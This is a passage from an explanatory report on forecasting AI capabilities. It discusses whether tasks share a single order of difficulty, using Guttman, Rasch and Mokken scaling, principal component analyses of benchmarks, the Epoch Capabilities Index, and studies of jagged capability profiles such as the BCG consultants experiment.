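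Some evidence suggests that Davidson's best guess for the start was too high. Workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues accepted about 60% of language models' answers. If AI can already do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is 7 to 8 OOMs. However, the study favoured tasks suited to language models, and Davidson counts a task only if a company could profitably hand it over to AI within a year, which requires much more than one acceptable answer. The requirement for AGI could also be far below 10³⁶ FLOP, which would narrow the gap.

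The distances between thresholds vary in benchmark results since 2020. METR found visual computer use about two years behind software, or roughly two orders of magnitude if effective compute grows tenfold a year. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, or half an order of magnitude at the same rate. Neither figure covers handling physical objects, so the largest distances may be missing.

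Average scores are easier to predict than the distances between thresholds. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that extrapolating one OOM ahead predicted average scores on large collections of tasks to within about 6 percentage points. It put human-level performance on one of them, BIG-Bench, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But an average can rise smoothly whether models reach the thresholds for its tasks together or one at a time over many OOMs, so predicting the average well is little evidence of how far apart the thresholds are.

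Turning dates into compute, as with computer use and ARC-AGI-3, also assumes that effective compute alone explains the progress. With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-6 Astra fails ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and passes it with another, so whether its training compute is enough depends on the harness. To estimate thresholds task by task, researchers would have to test many models on the same tasks with the same harness, and know how much compute each model took to train. Developers often keep that figure secret. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans almost one OOM, about twice the distance in the ARC-AGI-3 example.

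## Statistical tests for one scale of difficulty

Psychologists often need to know whether all the questions in a test measure one ability, and whether the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone who takes it. Their methods work just as well when the test-takers are AI models and the questions are tasks. A set of tasks can meet either condition without the other, but a forecaster who wants one order that always holds needs tasks that meet both.

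### Guttman's scale

In 1944 the social scientist Louis Guttman proposed a way to check whether yes-or-no results form a scale. If they do, you can work out which tasks a model can do from how many it can do. The table shows five imaginary models and five tasks, with the tasks that the most models can do on the left.

| Model | Add up figures | Translate a letter | Fill in a tax form | Fix a software bug | Plan a factory |
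|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | **no** | **yes** | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Model C can do three tasks, so we would expect it to do the three on the left. This is wrong about the tax form and the bug, which makes two errors. The other four rows are as expected. Guttman's *coefficient of reproducibility* is the share of cells that the totals predict correctly:

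1 − errors / cells = 1 − 2/25 = 0.92.

Models C and D form a crossing, meaning that each passes a task the other fails, so moving the bug to the left of the tax form would only move the two errors from C's row to D's.

By convention, researchers accept a coefficient of 0.90 or more as enough for a scale, so this table passes despite the crossing. Some researchers count errors more leniently, as the fewest cells that would have to change to make the pattern perfect. Here only one cell would have to change, which raises the coefficient to 0.96.

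Very easy and very hard tasks also raise the coefficient. Someone who simply guessed the more common result for each task would get 19 of the 25 cells right and six wrong. The scale reduces these errors to two. This reduction of two thirds, called the *coefficient of scalability*, is a fairer measure of how much the ordering contributes.

Guttman's method treats every unexpected result as an error in the scale, even one caused by bad luck. To allow for luck, psychologists work with the probability of success.

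### When tasks can swap places and models can't

*Item response theory* relates the chance of success to a system's ability and a task's difficulty. The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, is

*p* = σ(*s* − *d*),

where *s* is the system's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula for time horizons. A system has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance at a task one unit easier and a 27% chance at a task one unit harder. All the curves have the same shape, so if translation is easier than bookkeeping for one system, it is easier for all of them.

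The two-parameter version gives each task its own slope *k*:

*p* = σ(*k* × (*s* − *d*)).

Suppose translation has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5, and bookkeeping has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2. Bookkeeping might have the steeper slope because its rules are clear, so a system that has learned them nearly always succeeds. People who judge translations, by contrast, often disagree.

| Ability | Translation | Bookkeeping |
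|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

Weak systems do better at translation than at bookkeeping, and strong systems do better at bookkeeping, although the systems differ in only one ability. The strong systems do better than the weak ones at both tasks, so this isn't a crossing.

When success rises more steeply with ability on one task than on another, changing the pass mark can reverse the order of their thresholds. Suppose that at a 50% pass mark, translation requires an ability of 0 and bookkeeping an ability of 1. If bookkeeping has the steeper curve, then at 90% translation might require 4.4 and bookkeeping only 2.1. Epoch AI fits a separate curve to each real benchmark, and some of these curves are much steeper than others.

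If success depends on a single ability, and the chance of success on every task rises with that ability, then the more able model has a better chance at every task. This holds even if the chance rises more steeply for some tasks than for others. Suppose model X gets 80% on a programming benchmark and 60% on a geography benchmark, while model Y gets 60% and 70%. X would need more ability than Y to explain the programming scores and less to explain the geography scores. A reliable *rank inversion*, in which two models swap places between two benchmarks, is therefore evidence against a single ability.

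The inversion is more reliable if each model answers more questions. With 100 geography questions each, Y's lead of ten points is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 each, the same lead is almost five standard errors. There are also 8,550 ways to choose two models and two benchmarks from 20 models and 10 benchmarks, so a search through all of them will find some inversions by chance.

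### Mokken's condition for one order

In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken separated these ideas without assuming any particular shape of curve. His weaker model makes three assumptions:

- Systems differ in one relevant ability.
- The chance of success at a task never falls as ability rises.
- Among systems of equal ability, success at one task doesn't make success at another more or less likely.

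His stronger model also requires that the curves never intersect, so the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. Translation and bookkeeping satisfy the weaker model but not the stronger one.

The weaker model is enough for nested thresholds at any one pass mark, but the order of the tasks can change with the mark. In the example, every system that passes translation at 90% also passes bookkeeping, while at 50% the reverse is true. An order that holds at every pass mark needs the stronger model. Forecasters could do without the stronger model if they used one pass mark throughout, but employers may set different marks for different tasks. They may accept a first draft that is usable 60% of the time and still insist that 99% of payslips are correct.

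The usual measure of how well results fit a Mokken scale is Loevinger's coefficient *H*. It compares how often systems do a harder task but fail an easier one with how often this would happen if the tasks were unrelated:

*H* = 1 − observed reversals / expected reversals.

The table of five models has one reversal, in C's row, if we count the tax form as the easier of the two tied tasks. The expected number of reversals for these two tasks is the number of models times the share that fail the tax form times the share that fix the bug, or 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. The expected numbers for all pairs of tasks add up to 3.4, so *H* is 1 − 1/3.4, or about 0.71. By convention, a scale is strong if *H* is above 0.5.

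A high *H* supports the weaker model, but the tasks' curves may still cross. To test for a common order, researchers can divide the systems into weak and strong groups and check whether the tasks have the same order of difficulty in both. METR's time-horizon curves can't provide this test because they are fitted on the assumption that success falls as human time rises, which puts the tasks in the same order for every model. Each model has its own slope, so one model can do better than another on short tasks and worse on long ones.

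*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses a related method to find faulty questions in AI benchmarks. For each pair of questions, the method measures how well the result on one predicts the result on the other, allowing only prediction curves that never fall. It flags questions that fit badly with the rest. On three benchmarks in which reviewers had already found bad questions, it worked at least as well as the usual statistics.

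An apparent exception to a single ordering may just be a question with a wrong answer key, so anyone looking for exceptions should check for such faults. But removing every question that fits badly would make the benchmark look more one-dimensional than it was, so someone has to review these questions and decide which are faulty and which test a different skill.

### What one component can explain

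Studies of AI models more often use their average scores on whole benchmarks. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of these scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is the first component, and each later component captures as much as possible of what is left. If *K* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

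(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the first component's share of the variance is 81%, so that share is mostly another way of stating the average correlation.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 openly available language models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all eight. Adding a second component, which emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third, mainly for programming, raised the total to about 97%.

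Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Effective compute could account for the difference if one family were more efficient at everything. But Ruan and colleagues' equations allow a family to be efficient in one component and inefficient in another, as one might expect of models trained mostly on code.

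They predicted harder abilities from a weighted sum of the components. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict how well GPT-4 would do in tests of AI agents. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this approach predicts performance more accurately than compute or parameter counts do. These results are good evidence that a few numbers can summarise a language model, but weaker evidence that one number can, because the predictions use several components.

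Three more studies found one large component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method that separates what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared AI benchmarks with the tests psychologists use to study general intelligence. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries.

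| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 79.4% |

Even with shares this high, many pairs of models can change order from one benchmark to another. The average rank correlation between Zhu's benchmarks is 0.79. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a fifth of model pairs rank in opposite orders on two typical benchmarks. Some of these inversions are noise, but we can't tell how many from the size of the component.

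Researchers also disagree about how many components to keep. A common rule, *parallel analysis*, keeps only those larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Zhu found one component using this rule. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation in its data, but that up to three met the same rule. Zhu cites a study of 29 models that found three factors and a study of 60 models that found eight using a looser rule. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for rating what each test question demands, treats such conflicts as a sign that the collections of tests are not yet suitable for this kind of analysis.

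Zhu also ran a more practical test, leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting the models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, an average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The average did better than the three factors with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall. A single number therefore predicts most of the variation in these scores, but it probably misses something useful, even when there is only one factor by the usual rule.

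Krakauer suggests that the general component may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models, some of which specialised in long reasoning. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. With four, even unrelated benchmarks would produce a large first component by chance. Leading models were also close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks, so small errors could change their order. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant component, though it mixes models of different ages.

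### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single number, even when different models took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses the two-parameter formula with a model's average score on a benchmark in place of its chance of success at one task. A computer then searches for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

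Researchers can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025 only through other models that share benchmarks with each, so the sets of benchmarks need to overlap. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three scores or fewer. The data don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so Ho and colleagues set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common sense. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

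On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

This comes close to what a forecaster with an automation function needs, because it puts many tests on one scale of difficulty. Distances on that scale can also be converted into compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute raised capability by an average of about 0.39 units. If the algorithms stayed the same, two benchmarks one unit apart would then differ by about 2.6 orders of magnitude in training compute. The figures for the individual families give differences from 2.2 to 3.6 orders of magnitude.

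Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and there is little information about where their curves rise. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. This is a problem for forecasting, since the last tasks before full automation will be among the hardest.

Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number can describe a model, though they say this isn't really true. When they tested the assumption, its predictions explained on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. Some of the errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying places in pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

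### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in these exceptions. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explains only about half the variation in scores, much less than in the other studies. The second is borderline statistically significant, and the rest look like noise.

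Models that score high on the second component tend to do well at office work and using a computer, and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 is at the low end. The component is borderline, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and agents.

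Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, but the abilities improve together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

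The difference matters a great deal for tasks that nobody has worked on yet. In the deep world, progress on existing benchmarks should carry over to them. In the contingent world, performance on them may not improve until a developer collects the right training data, and developers could change the order of progress by choosing what data to collect. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though that training may also improve other abilities.

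One possible test is to give models an unusual benchmark they haven't trained for and see whether their scores correlate with their general capability. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on.

### How a common trend can mislead

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which alone can produce a large first principal component. Suppose ten abilities have nothing in common except that they all improve over time. If release dates account for 80% of the variation in each score, any two scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component captures (1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10, or 82%, of the variation. Among models released on the same day, the scores would be uncorrelated.

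Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own comparisons, where the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Its scores for METR's time horizons cover models from a version of GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Models released so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that include only recent models.

Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each model's scores the part that its release date predicted. The largest factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large. Much of the common factor seems to remain, perhaps because large models are better than small ones released at the same time. This suggests that more compute helps with many kinds of task at once, which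 is encouraging for forecasters who want to predict AI progress from compute.

Even so, most of these benchmarks involve text, mathematics or code. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of his main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the studies includes folding clothes or repairing a pipe. Tasks that AI can't yet do at all are also missing, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero has no variation to explain.

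The components also don't show which benchmarks are harder. The analysis compares each score with the benchmark's average, so adding 30 points to every model's score on one benchmark wouldn't change the components. Even if the first component captured all the variation, it would show only that the models keep the same relative positions on every benchmark. A forecaster couldn't use it to work out which tasks come first or how far apart they are.

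There is much less evidence about whether tasks have the same order of difficulty for different models. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, found that the performance of six AI systems varied more across cognitive abilities than across model families. If the families share the same strengths and weaknesses, tasks may have a fairly stable order for current systems even without a single underlying ability. But the six systems were trained by similar methods, so the result can't show whether the order would be the same for systems trained by a new method.

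The first component can also be large even if one task is unrelated to the rest. Suppose 19 benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and a twentieth, for managing a project over several months, is uncorrelated with them. The first component still captures 86% of the variation in all 20. The exception hardly matters for predicting when AI will be able to do half of all tasks. But Davidson's FLOP gap ends only when AI can do every cognitive task, so its size could depend almost entirely on the twentieth benchmark.

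## Uneven capability profiles of language models

Language models do very well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder to people. Researchers call this pattern *jagged*. The word became common through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

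### The consultants' experiment

The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Each first did a task without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts.

About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews.

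| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 improved answer quality by 30 to 34%, and consultants who used it reached the last question in about a quarter less time. On the brand task, it made them an average of 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Raters nevertheless found their recommendations more coherent, so the wrong answers were also more convincing.

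Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the two assignments to be about equally complex, and the consultants knew both kinds of work well. Human judgement of difficulty was therefore a poor guide to where GPT-4 would help. But the experiment can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers looked for a problem that consultants couldn't solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. They revised the assignments several times after trials. They also measured people working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, so part of the loss came from consultants who trusted it too much.

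The result is also compatible with a single ordering of tasks for machines, because it concerns only one model, from the spring of 2023.

### Which uneven profiles break the ordering

A *capability profile* lists how good a system is at each of several abilities. Suppose four systems have the following levels.

| System | Knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 6 |
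| D | 5 | 4 |

A and B differ in overall level, but both score four points higher on knowledge than on planning. If every system had this same gap, one number *L* would describe each system, with knowledge equal to *L* + 3 and planning equal to *L* − 1. A task that needs knowledge of 6 would require *L* = 3, and a task that needs planning of 4 would require *L* = 5. Every task would have a threshold on one scale, even though each system's profile is very uneven.

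C has a flatter profile, but it is better than the other three at both abilities, so it can do everything they can. Profiles can therefore change shape as systems grow and still fit a single ordering, as long as no ability gets worse. The change does make forecasting harder, because someone who had seen only A and B would expect planning to rise one point for each point of knowledge, and would predict that systems will manage tasks that need planning later than they actually do.

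D can do the planning task but not the knowledge task, while A and B can do the reverse, so no single ordering of the two tasks fits all three systems. The strengths and weaknesses of one system alone can't show this.

### Ten abilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from a century of tests on people, and scores each ability out of 10, for a maximum total of 100.

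| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both very uneven, and their shapes differ. GPT-5 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 in reasoning and no higher in storing memories. But it did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so the two profiles don't cross. At this level of detail, they are like A and C in the imaginary example.

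GPT-4 scored zero for hearing because it couldn't process sound at all, so that gap reflects what OpenAI had built into the model. Total scores could also differ between graders, because Hendrycks and colleagues let people grade the systems by hand.

A system that scores low on an ability can sometimes still do tasks that call for it, because users can work around the weakness. A model that can't store long-term memories can still work on a large program if someone puts all the code into its input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that supplying everything in the input takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

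### Knowledge from size, reasoning from longer answers

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure capability profiles by first rating what each test question requires. They wrote 18 scales: 11 for cognitive abilities, five for areas of knowledge and two for other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

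A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and the researchers estimated the abilities of 15 models from the questions they got right. They can then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new question. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third is much higher than the question demands.

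Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended largely on its size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding people. Developers can therefore improve different abilities by using compute in different ways. A large model that answers immediately may know more than a small reasoning model but be worse at logic, so their ranking would depend on the task.

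*GATE* uses a single exchange rate between training and inference compute. That rate can't be right for both solving a logic puzzle and recalling an obscure fact if longer reasoning helps much more with the puzzle.

### Six systems with similar profiles

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied a similar method to three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). They took 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and had two language models rate each question's demands on 18 abilities. They then dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged those that the same questions tended to require, which left eight.

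For a question that needs only one ability, they used the Rasch model's formula, with the rated demand as the question's difficulty and an added constant shared by all the systems. For a question that needs several abilities, the ability that falls furthest short of its rated demand counts most.

| Ability | Average level of the six systems |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 |
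| Language | 4.02 |
| Integrating information and control | 3.70 |
| Memory of events | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 |

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Factual knowledge was the strongest ability of every system except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best at social cognition. Planning, instrumental reasoning and *object permanence* (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were consistently weak. Average scores were 3.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.38 for Gemini 3 Flash and between about 2.6 and 2.9 for the others.

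The rating scales could produce part of this similarity, which makes it weaker evidence for a single ordering than it looks. A demand of 4 for one ability isn't necessarily as hard as a demand of 4 for another. If the raters had put every factual question one level higher, the formula would have given every system about one more point for factual knowledge, making that peak taller in all six profiles.

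Comparing two systems on the same ability avoids this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, while the next-best system, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 2.37. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly ahead at integrating information, by 5.06 to 4.90, but that lead of 0.16 is less than half the typical uncertainty of either estimate. The study therefore found a clear difference in shape between the profiles of the two best systems, but no reliable crossing, in which each system leads on a different ability.

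It also left out Anthropic's Claude models, which stood out in Epoch AI's analysis, and included few very demanding questions, so it may have missed other differences in the shape of models' capability profiles.

The lack of a common unit is an even bigger problem for ordinary benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra scores about ten percentage points higher on OSWorld 2.0 than on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but this doesn't show that it is better at using a computer than at learning new games. The first score would rise if the designers added easy tasks, and the second also depends on the number of actions.

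A system's rank among people could serve as a common unit, making scores easier to compare. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and a sample of people, then reporting where each system would rank on ten cognitive faculties. The profiles it presents are hypothetical. But ranks also depend on how much people differ. Where people perform almost equally well, a tiny improvement could move a system from the bottom of the sample to the top.

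### Gaps between known answers

Gans offers a mathematical model of why performance is so uneven. Tasks are points on a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer varies along the line like a random walk. An AI model has the right answers at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing a straight line from each known answer to the next. For a task at *x*, between known answers at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

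(*x* − *a*) × (*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at a known answer and largest halfway between two known answers. It is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units wide and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units wide. A user who can't see where the known answers are can't tell which tasks are safe.

Users also run into the wide gaps more often than one might expect. If gaps of 2 and 8 units alternate, the average gap is 5 units. But a task picked at random falls in a wide gap four times out of five, so the average gap around a task is

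0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8.

Gans represents scaling as an increase in the density of known answers. Doubling the density reduces the gaps to 1 and 4 units and halves the average error, but four fifths of tasks still fall in the wider gaps. The model improves everywhere but remains just as uneven in relative terms.

The effect on the ordering depends on which answers are added. If a new model keeps all of its predecessor's known answers and gains more, its expected error can't be larger on any task. Two developers with different data would have gaps in different places, so each developer's model would do better than the other's on some tasks.

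Gans derives these conclusions from his assumptions and doesn't test them on a real language model. The claim that scaling leaves relative unevenness unchanged depends on new known answers being scattered as randomly as the old ones. A developer who finds the widest gaps and collects data for them would make the profile more even.

### Uneven training pressure

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look for the cause in the training process. Training consists of many small updates, each of which reduces the model's error on its training objective. An update improves an ability only as far as the two point in the same direction:

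gain in ability *i* ≈ −*η* × ⟨∇*C*ᵢ, *g*⟩.

Here *η* is the step size, *g* is the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and ∇*C*ᵢ is the direction in which ability *i* rises fastest. The angle brackets measure how well the two directions match.

Suppose a language model's training objective mostly rewards predicting the next few words and gives a weight of only 0.02 to plans that stay coherent over many pages. An update that fully served planning would improve planning by 1 unit, while an update that served only word prediction would improve it by 0.01. Each training step then improves planning by at most 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.03 units, while an ability that matches the main objective could improve by about 1. Over many steps this produces a large gap, and more training of the same kind improves both abilities without removing the cause of the gap.

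Training one ability can also affect others. Training a model on programming may improve its logical reasoning if both rely on the same internal features, but may damage another ability if the two require conflicting updates. Capabilities should be most uneven when most of the training targets a few abilities and the others benefit little from it.

Shu and Wei's central theorem is that concentrated pressure produces uneven gains. This is nearly true by definition, because they measure an ability's share of the pressure by how much each update improves it, relative to the improvement in all abilities. Their predictions are more informative. They expect uneven pressure early in training to predict later unevenness better than a model's size does, and they expect a separate training objective for planning to revive that ability. They describe their work as primarily theoretical and report no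 experiments that test these predictions.

### A network that learned part of its task

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, tested the question on small networks, using a game with a known right answer for every position. Each round has a board with four weights placed in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch changes the probabilities of a low, middling or high total on the next board, and the network has to predict those probabilities.

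Tsiokos trained networks only on the final prediction, then tested whether a simple program could recover the totals from their internal states. After training, the program recovered the total in slot 1 on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks had learned addition unevenly, depending on what the final task required.

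Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits per prediction. But for some specially constructed board sequences, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, the whole difference between the switch being on and off. In later networks, nearly all the misread boards had a slot 1 total close to one of the two cutoffs. Results on these hard cases varied even with equal training compute. Three networks trained in the same way from different random starts misread 58, 328 and 87 of 24,435 boards.

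Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time:

- **Connection.** Some networks had also learned to calculate the totals, but the part that made the prediction didn't receive them. Connecting the two reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17.
- **Format.** Networks that received exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. Networks that received the same totals as ordinary numbers misread 317, 121 and 10.
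- **Further training.** Tsiokos took networks that calculated every total correctly and trained them on the prediction alone. With a standard training method, a single update left only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases correct.

The training data were the same within each of the first two comparisons, so unevenness can't come only from missing data, which is the sole cause in Gans's model. The third comparison shows that an ability can get worse when training rewards only something else, which fits Shu and Wei's account. Some failures remained even when the networks received perfect totals, and Tsiokos could not explain them.

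This demonstration covers only networks with about 40,000 parameters and one family of artificial tasks. Even GPT-1 had nearly 3,000 times as many parameters. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models learn the parts of their tasks in the same uneven way.

### Are the profiles getting flatter?

Whether GPT-5 has a flatter capability profile than GPT-4 depends on how one measures flatness. The standard deviation of the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report for each model rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so the profile became more uneven in absolute terms. But the average score more than doubled, so the spread relative to the average fell by almost half.

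A test that caps the score for each ability will eventually make profiles look flatter even if they aren't. GPT-5 already has the maximum of 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing. Further progress in those abilities won't raise its scores, while any progress in memory or vision will reduce the measured spread.

Some gaps have closed quickly. In Prunty and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the other systems most in planning, which is one of their weak abilities. That lead and GPT-6 Astra's rapid gain on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that developers can fill particular gaps, a possibility that Gans's model leaves out. But object permanence and instrumental reasoning were still among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities.

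There is no good evidence yet of a general trend towards flatter profiles. A proper test would measure the same abilities over several generations of models, using questions hard enough that no model gets the maximum score, and none of these studies does that.

A model's capabilities can also become more even overall while its weakest one doesn't improve. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

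## When a newer or larger model does worse

If a model does worse than its predecessor at some task, that contradicts a single ordering of tasks only if the model can also do something its predecessor can't. The decline must also reflect a change in the model's ability rather than the way it was tested. One of the best-known declines came from a change in how a model responded to a particular prompt, and small declines can easily be due to chance.

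### Newer models can have less compute

The ordering ranks models by compute, so a newer model doesn't necessarily rank higher. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

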